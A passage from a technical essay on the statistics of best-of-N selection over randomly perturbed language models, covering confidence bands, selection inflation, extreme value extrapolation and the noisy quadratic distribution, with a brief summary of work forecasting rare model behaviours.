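The guarantee of exact coverage requires continuous scores, but accuracies on 200 prompts come in steps of half a point and often tie. Lourie and colleagues leave open whether their preferred bands remain valid with ties, and suggest bands based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which do remain valid but have the same width everywhere. With 5,000 scores, these bands put F within 1.9 percentage points of its estimate. The median best of 1,000 depends on the top 0.07% of scores, a fraction much smaller than that margin, so the bands give no upper limit for it. They stop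 being useful at about N = 35.

### How many perturbations an upper limit needs

Let m be the median best of N, so that F(m)^N = 0.5. One perturbation scores at most m with probability 0.5^(1/N), and all M do so with probability 0.5^(M/N). The highest of the M scores therefore exceeds m with probability

1 − 0.5^(M/N)

| M divided by N | Chance that the highest score exceeds the median best of N |
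|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4.3 | 95% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 6.6 | 99% |

If none of the M observed scores exceeds m, the median best-of-N score, the data can't show how far above them m lies. To keep the chance of this at or below 5%, M must be at least 4.3 times N. A 95% upper limit on m therefore needs that many scores, unless the researcher makes an assumption about the upper tail. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) makes such an assumption.

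Meeting the requirement takes a lot of computation at the scale of RandOpt's main results. An upper limit for the best of 5,000 requires about 21,600 perturbations, or 4.3 million answers if each perturbation is tested on 200 prompts. The 5,000 perturbations from a single search are enough to give an upper limit only for N up to about 1,150.

A band that covers many values of N at once needs still more data. For DeBERTaV3, Lourie and colleagues found that an 80% band extends up to N only if M is about 6.25 times N, whereas an 80% upper limit at a single N would need M to be only 2.3 times N.

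When only one N matters, a simpler interval is available. With M = 5,000 and N = 1,000, the number of scores above m, the median best of 1,000, has a binomial distribution with a mean of about 3.5, and it lies between 1 and 8 with probability 96%. The interval from the ninth-highest score to the highest is therefore a 96% interval for m. Ties can only raise its coverage. In the running example, it typically runs from 68.8% to 71.0%.

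### The bands cover perturbation randomness alone

F describes scores on one particular pool. If that pool is 2.6 points easier than average, the same interval typically runs from 71.4% to 73.6%. It is as narrow as before and still has 96% coverage for the best of 1,000 *on those prompts*, but it lies well above the 69.6% median for an average pool and even further above the winners' average true score of 64.3%.

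Published intervals often have the opposite gap, showing only how results might change with other evaluation examples. This is true of the intervals from Dufour and colleagues and of the 95% intervals in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026). The latter come from 10,000 redraws of the evaluation examples, which, as the paper notes, add numerical precision but no data. The paper's smallest evaluation set has 45 examples, so its interval is wide.

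### A model report

Reports often omit the information needed to interpret a best score. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none gave all the details on their list. Bajgar and colleagues searched the 194 papers from a 2017 machine-learning conference and found the phrase "confidence interval" in 11.

A full report for the running example could look like this. The researcher scores five independent batches of 1,000 perturbations on the same 200 prompts, then tests the highest-scoring perturbation from each batch on 1,000 held-out prompts. The results are invented but typical.

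| Batch | Best measured score | Held-out score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.5% | 62.3% |
| 2 | 71.5% | 64.1% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 66.3% |
| 4 | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| 5 | 70.5% | 63.4% |
| **Average** | **70.1%** | **64.4%** |

The next table gives the intervals around these averages.

| Source of randomness | Interval for the best measured score | Interval for the held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| New perturbations, same prompts | 69.0% to 71.5% | 62.3% to 66.5% |
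| New prompts, same perturbations | 64.9% to 75.3% | 61.9% to 66.9% |
| Both | 64.8% to 75.4% | 61.5% to 67.3% |

The perturbation interval for the best measured score runs from the ninth-highest to the highest of all 5,000 scores, so strictly it is a 96% interval for the median. The prompt interval uses a standard deviation of 2.6 points, the square root of the prompt variance from the earlier procedure that combines batches and redraws.

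For the held-out score, the perturbation interval comes from the spread among the five winners. Their standard deviation is 1.7 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.75 points. With only five values, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The prompt interval comes from redrawing the 1,000 held-out prompts, using the same redraw for all five winners, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points.

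The intervals that account for both perturbation and evaluation-set randomness are based on the sum of the two squared standard errors. This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because both errors include the luck in how well a winning perturbation suits the prompts.

The report can then state the result in two sentences:

Five independent searches each selected the best of N = 1,000 weight perturbations on the same n = 200 prompts. The winners averaged 70.1% on those prompts and 64.4% on 1,000 held-out prompts, where the unperturbed model scored 60.2%. The 95% interval for the held-out average is 62.3% to 66.5% when it accounts for randomness in the perturbations alone, 61.9% to 66.9% for the held-out prompts alone, and 61.5% to 67.3% for both.

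The sentences give intervals only for the held-out average because the intervals in the other column can mislead. Even the widest of these, 64.8% to 75.4%, excludes the winners' held-out average of 64.4%. That interval predicts the scores that similar searches would measure, including the inflation, not how good their winners would be.

The average gain over the unperturbed model on the same held-out prompts is 4.2 points. The 95% interval, which accounts for randomness in both the perturbations and the evaluation set, is about 1.5 to 6.9 points.

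The held-out intervals leave out variation from the choice of selection prompts, because the winners of all five batches were selected on the same 200 prompts. If one kind of perturbation happened to score well on those prompts, all five winners might be of that kind, and their spread would be too small. A researcher with enough labelled prompts could use a separate pool to select each batch's winner.

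Someone who plans to deploy a single model needs a different interval. The natural choice is the winner of batch 2, which has the highest measured score of all 5,000 candidates. It got 641 of the 1,000 held-out prompts right. Its perturbation is now fixed, so only the prompts contribute uncertainty. For marks of right or wrong, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which performed well in its tests on small evaluation sets. With p as the share of correct answers, n as the number of held-out prompts and z = 1.96, the interval is

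(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which gives 61.1% to 67.0% for this model.

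## Can the result be extended to more perturbations than were tried?

Forecasting the best score among a million perturbations from a search over 1,000 requires an assumption about the upper tail of the scores, meaning how quickly scores become rarer beyond the highest one observed. Even if the forecast of the best measured score is correct, part of that score will be due to luck. The table extends the running example, assuming that both true scores and ranking noise remain normally distributed. Scores are in points above the average candidate.

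| N | κ_N | Best measured score | True score of the chosen candidate | Best true score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 14.6 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 8.1 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million raises the best measured score by 4.9 points, of which 2.2 are real improvement. Testing a million candidates takes 200 million answers. Testing 1,000 candidates on 3,200 prompts each would take about a sixtieth as many answers and give a true lead of 6.2 points, nearly as large as the true lead from a million candidates.

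### The three limiting forms of a maximum

Extreme value theory studies the largest or smallest of many draws. Its central result, the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. It concerns the largest of N independent draws, rescaled by subtracting one constant and dividing by another, where both constants may depend on N. If this rescaled maximum settles into a fixed distribution as N grows, that distribution has one of three forms.

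| Upper tail of a single draw | Limiting form | What happens to the maximum as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Thins out slowly, like a power of the value | Fréchet | Each tenfold increase in N multiplies it by about the same factor |
| Thins out quickly without a fixed end, like an exponential or normal curve | Gumbel | It keeps rising slowly |
| Stops at a finite limit | Weibull | It closes in on the limit |

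Morozov (2022) points out in *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity* that almost all textbook continuous distributions meet the theorem's condition. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, which rules out the Fréchet form, but a Gumbel form can still be a good approximation when the scores are far below 100%.

### Fitting the scores above a threshold

Forecasters usually fit a curve to all the scores above some high threshold u, since a single maximum carries little information. The standard curve is the *generalized Pareto distribution*, which Yue, Martinez Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error*, use for earthquake magnitudes. Among scores above u, the share that exceed it by more than x is

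(1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, a ξ of zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at u − s/ξ. After fitting s and ξ, the forecaster extends the curve to a score that only one candidate in a million would exceed.

For normal scores, ξ approaches zero as the threshold rises, but so slowly that the choice of curve matters a great deal. In the running example, the top 5% of candidates score above 64.9%. With that threshold, an exponential tail with the correct average excess predicts that the best of a million candidates will score 19.2 points above the average candidate, but the correct figure is 14.6. A curve that also matches the variance of the excesses has ξ = −0.13 and predicts 13.3 points.

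Those errors would remain even with unlimited data above this threshold. A search over 1,000 candidates supplies only about 50 scores above it, which leaves a standard error of about 0.12 on ξ. The estimate of ξ could therefore easily come out as 0 or −0.25, and with the same average excess, these values give forecasts of 19.2 and 10.8 points. A higher threshold would reduce the error from the curve's shape but leave even fewer scores to fit.

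### A forecast over prompts

Extrapolation has worked reasonably well in a related problem where the extreme is taken over prompts instead of models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a model on a few hundred queries to predict its worst response to a very large number of queries. The model stays fixed, and each query has an *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model responds to it with a given harmful output. Their forecast has three steps.

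1. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line corresponds to an exponential tail, the Gumbel case. Jones and colleagues tested it with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, but 72% of them fell within one order of magnitude. A normal curve fitted to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. In the running example, the normal curve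 is correct and an exponential tail gives forecasts that are too high, so neither shape is safe to assume by default.

Jones and colleagues note that relying on ten scores makes the method sensitive to which queries were in the test, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the worst of many unseen queries from estimates of each query's risk. It calculates the chance that all n queries stay below a risk level by raising the share of queries below that level to the power n. For any level above the highest observed risk, the observed share is 100%, so the formula predicts no chance of a riskier query unless the forecaster adds a model of the tail.

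Most of the scores in Jones and colleagues' tests contain almost no measurement noise, because the probability of a specific output can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. In a smaller experiment, they estimated the probabilities from 100 to 500 sampled answers per query. Luck inflates the highest of these estimates, just as it inflates the best measured score, so accurate forecasts of that maximum don't show that the method can forecast the highest true probability.

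### When noise makes the tail

A perturbed model's accuracy on 200 prompts is a much noisier measurement. Yue and colleagues explain that this noise distorts the tail because many more candidates have true scores just below a high threshold than just above it. Symmetric errors therefore push more candidates up across the threshold than down. In the running example, only one or two of 1,000 candidates have a true score above 66%, but about 23 have a measured score above it. On average, fewer than one of those 23 is truly above 66%. A curve fitted to such scores gives biased forecasts with intervals that are too narrow.

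The problem is worst when true scores have an upper limit. Suppose the true scores in the running example are spread evenly between 56.5% and 63.5%, which keeps their mean at 60% and τ at 2 points. The ranking noise is still normal, with ω² = 5.

| True scores | N | Best measured score | True score of the chosen candidate | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 14.6 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
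| Evenly spread | 1,000 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Evenly spread | 1,000,000 | 13.1 | 3.0 | 10.1 |

With evenly spread true scores, the larger search raises the best measured score by 4 points but the chosen candidate's true score by only about a quarter of a point. Even if we could forecast the 13.1 perfectly, we would learn almost nothing about how good the chosen model is. We can't tell which case applies from the best score of one search, because 9.1 and 9.7 differ by less than the 1-point standard deviation between batches.

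Brunel, Klusowski and Yang (2018), in *Estimation of convex supports from noisy measurements*, prove a general version of this result. If values with an upper limit are measured with normal noise of standard deviation ω, the largest of N measurements is close to the limit plus ω√(2 ln N) when N is large. The limit doesn't change with N, so the largest measurement keeps growing because of the noise.

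Subtracting ω√(2 ln N) from the best measured score gives an estimate that converges very slowly to the limit. Its error shrinks roughly as 1/√(ln N), even when ω is known exactly. In the example with evenly spread scores, the true limit is 3.5 points above the average candidate's score. The estimate is, on average, only 0.8 points above that score with 1,000 candidates and 1.3 points above it with a million.

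Adding prompts helps much more than adding candidates. Morozov studied when the largest of N noisy estimates behaves like the largest true value, with each estimate based on its own sample of observations. If the true values have no upper limit and the noise is normal, this holds even when N grows almost exponentially with the number of observations per estimate. If the true values have an upper limit, the conditions may be stricter.

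These results describe what happens as both numbers grow, so they don't guarantee that 200 prompts are enough. In the running example with normal true scores, 200 is too few, because the best measured score is 3.2 points above the best true score, while the best true score varies between batches with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. With 3,200 prompts, the gap falls to about 0.2 points, and the top measured scores become a reasonable guide to the top true scores.

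In practice, noise can produce the upper tail of the selection scores. In the GSM8K search by Cendra and colleagues, the highest selection scores brought no further gain on new questions, though that search probably used Bayesian optimization rather than independent perturbations.

### The 100% ceiling and tied scores

In the running example, even the best of a million candidates has a measured score of only about 74.6%, so the 100% ceiling has little effect. The ceiling matters much more for accurate models. Suppose all the candidates have a true score of 95% and, for simplicity, independent errors on 200 prompts. The best measured score among 1,000 candidates averages 99.1%. For a million candidates, the normal formula gives an impossible 102.5%. About 35 of them would get every prompt right, so the best measured score would stop rising at 100%.

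Ties are also a problem well below the ceiling. Scores on 200 prompts come in steps of half a percentage point, so the ten highest of 1,000 scores in the running example take only about five different values. The generalized Pareto distribution and the straight-line method both assume continuous scores. A better fit treats a score of 67% as lying between 66.75% and 67.25%, and uses the probability of that interval. This handles the rounding but adds no information about scores beyond the highest one.

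### The noisy quadratic distribution

Separating the noise from the true scores requires a model of both. Lourie and colleagues, in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, built one for random searches over training settings. They assume that the average score falls away from its peak like a quadratic curve, so settings twice as far from the best ones lose four times as much. If γ independent directions matter, the volume of settings within a distance r of the peak is proportional to r^γ. The distance is proportional to the square root of the loss in score, so the share of settings with an average score above y is

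((β − y) / (β − α))^(γ/2)

for any y between α and β. Adding normal noise with standard deviation σ gives the *noisy quadratic distribution*. Its four parameters, for a search that maximizes the score, are:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β | Average score of the best possible settings |
| α | Lower end of the bounded part, which determines how closely scores cluster below β |
| γ | Effective number of settings that matter |
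| σ | Noise from repeating the training with a new random seed |

The evenly spread true scores above are a special case, with α = 56.5%, β = 63.5%, γ = 2 and σ equal to the ranking noise.

#### How well it fitted

Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 models with random settings in each of three cases: a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier. The distribution was meant to fit only the better scores, which turned out to be 44%, 57% and 34% of the total. It matched those scores almost perfectly.

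They also tested the noise assumption directly by retraining eight image-classifier settings from across the ranking 128 times each. The scores were close to normal for all but the worst settings, and the standard deviation was nearly constant among the better ones, at about 0.12 percentage points.

To test extrapolation, they fitted the distribution to 48 of the runs in each case. Confidence bands that assumed nothing about the tail became uninformative after 8 tries, while the noisy quadratic bands continued beyond 48. The noisy quadratic bands contained the true curve wherever the assumption-free bands did. This is encouraging, but it rests on one sample of 48 from each case, and the extrapolation can be checked only up to 1,024 tries, about 21 times the sample size. A forecast from 1,000 perturbations to a million would extrapolate by a factor of 1,000.

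#### Larger models and the effect of noise

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the distribution to scores from language models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. The effective number of settings fell towards one as the models grew, so good settings became easier to find. The share of scores used in the fit rose from 7% or 8% for the smallest models to as much as 50% for the largest.

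They calculate that without noise, the gap between the best of N tries and the best possible score shrinks as N^(−2/γ). A search that needs 100 tries when γ is 2 would need about 14 when γ is 1 and about 860 when γ is 3. They acknowledge that this calculation fails once there is noise. In the example with evenly spread true scores, the best of 1,000 candidates would come within 0.01 points of the best possible score without noise. With noise, the best measured score is 5.6 points above that limit, and the chosen candidate's true score is 0.7 points below it.

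*Small-Scale Experiments* also warns about long extrapolations over model size. Curves fitted to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes agreed near the data, but they gave very different estimates of the lowest loss a model could reach. The upper limit β is a similar quantity, so estimates of it also need caution.

### Adapting it to perturbed models

The noise in the noisy quadratic comes from training seeds, but the ranking noise of perturbed models comes mainly from the choice of prompts. The scores on individual prompts already give an estimate of ω, so a researcher can set σ to that estimate and fit only the other three parameters. Noise scales that produce different amounts of ranking noise need separate fits.

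This doesn't remove the shared error. If the pool is 2.6 points easier than average, the estimate of β will be 2.6 points too high. The ranking noise in the running example is also 2.2 points, much larger than the image classifier's seed noise of 0.12. Lourie and colleagues' theory requires the noise to be small, because otherwise the top scores include settings too far from the peak for the quadratic curve to hold.

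The bounded part is harder to justify. The theory describes searches over a few settings, where random tries often land close to the best values. RandOpt instead adds independent noise to every weight. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and a noise scale of 0.001, the perturbations have a length of about 38.7, with a standard deviation below 0.001. The candidates are therefore all almost the same distance from the original model, and none is likely to be close to a peak. If the score changes roughly in proportion to the change in weights, the true scores will be close to normal, with no visible limit to estimate.

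Even a few dozen relevant directions would make β very hard to find. Half the candidates have true scores in the upper half of the range between α and β when γ = 2, but only about one in four billion does when γ = 64. Cendra and colleagues restricted their search to 64 random directions, which is closer to the theory's setting than RandOpt is, but the search could still be far from reaching the limit.

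Yue and colleagues' approach assumes less about the distribution the scores come from. It describes most of the true values with a flexible curve and their upper tail with a generalized Pareto distribution, then adds normal noise before comparing the result with the measurements. They developed it for earthquakes at the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands, where experts expect magnitude errors of 0.1 to 0.3 units. The method allows the size of the error to vary between measurements, so it could also handle perturbations with different noise scales.

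It would still need many candidates. The measured scores in the two examples above differ only slightly in shape: their excess kurtosis is 0 when true scores are normal and −0.24 when they are evenly spread. The standard error of excess kurtosis is about 0.15 with 1,000 candidates and 0.07 with 5,000. A search over 1,000 perturbations therefore can't reliably distinguish the two cases, although the best of a million would have a true lead of 6.5 points in the normal case and 3.0 in the evenly spread case.
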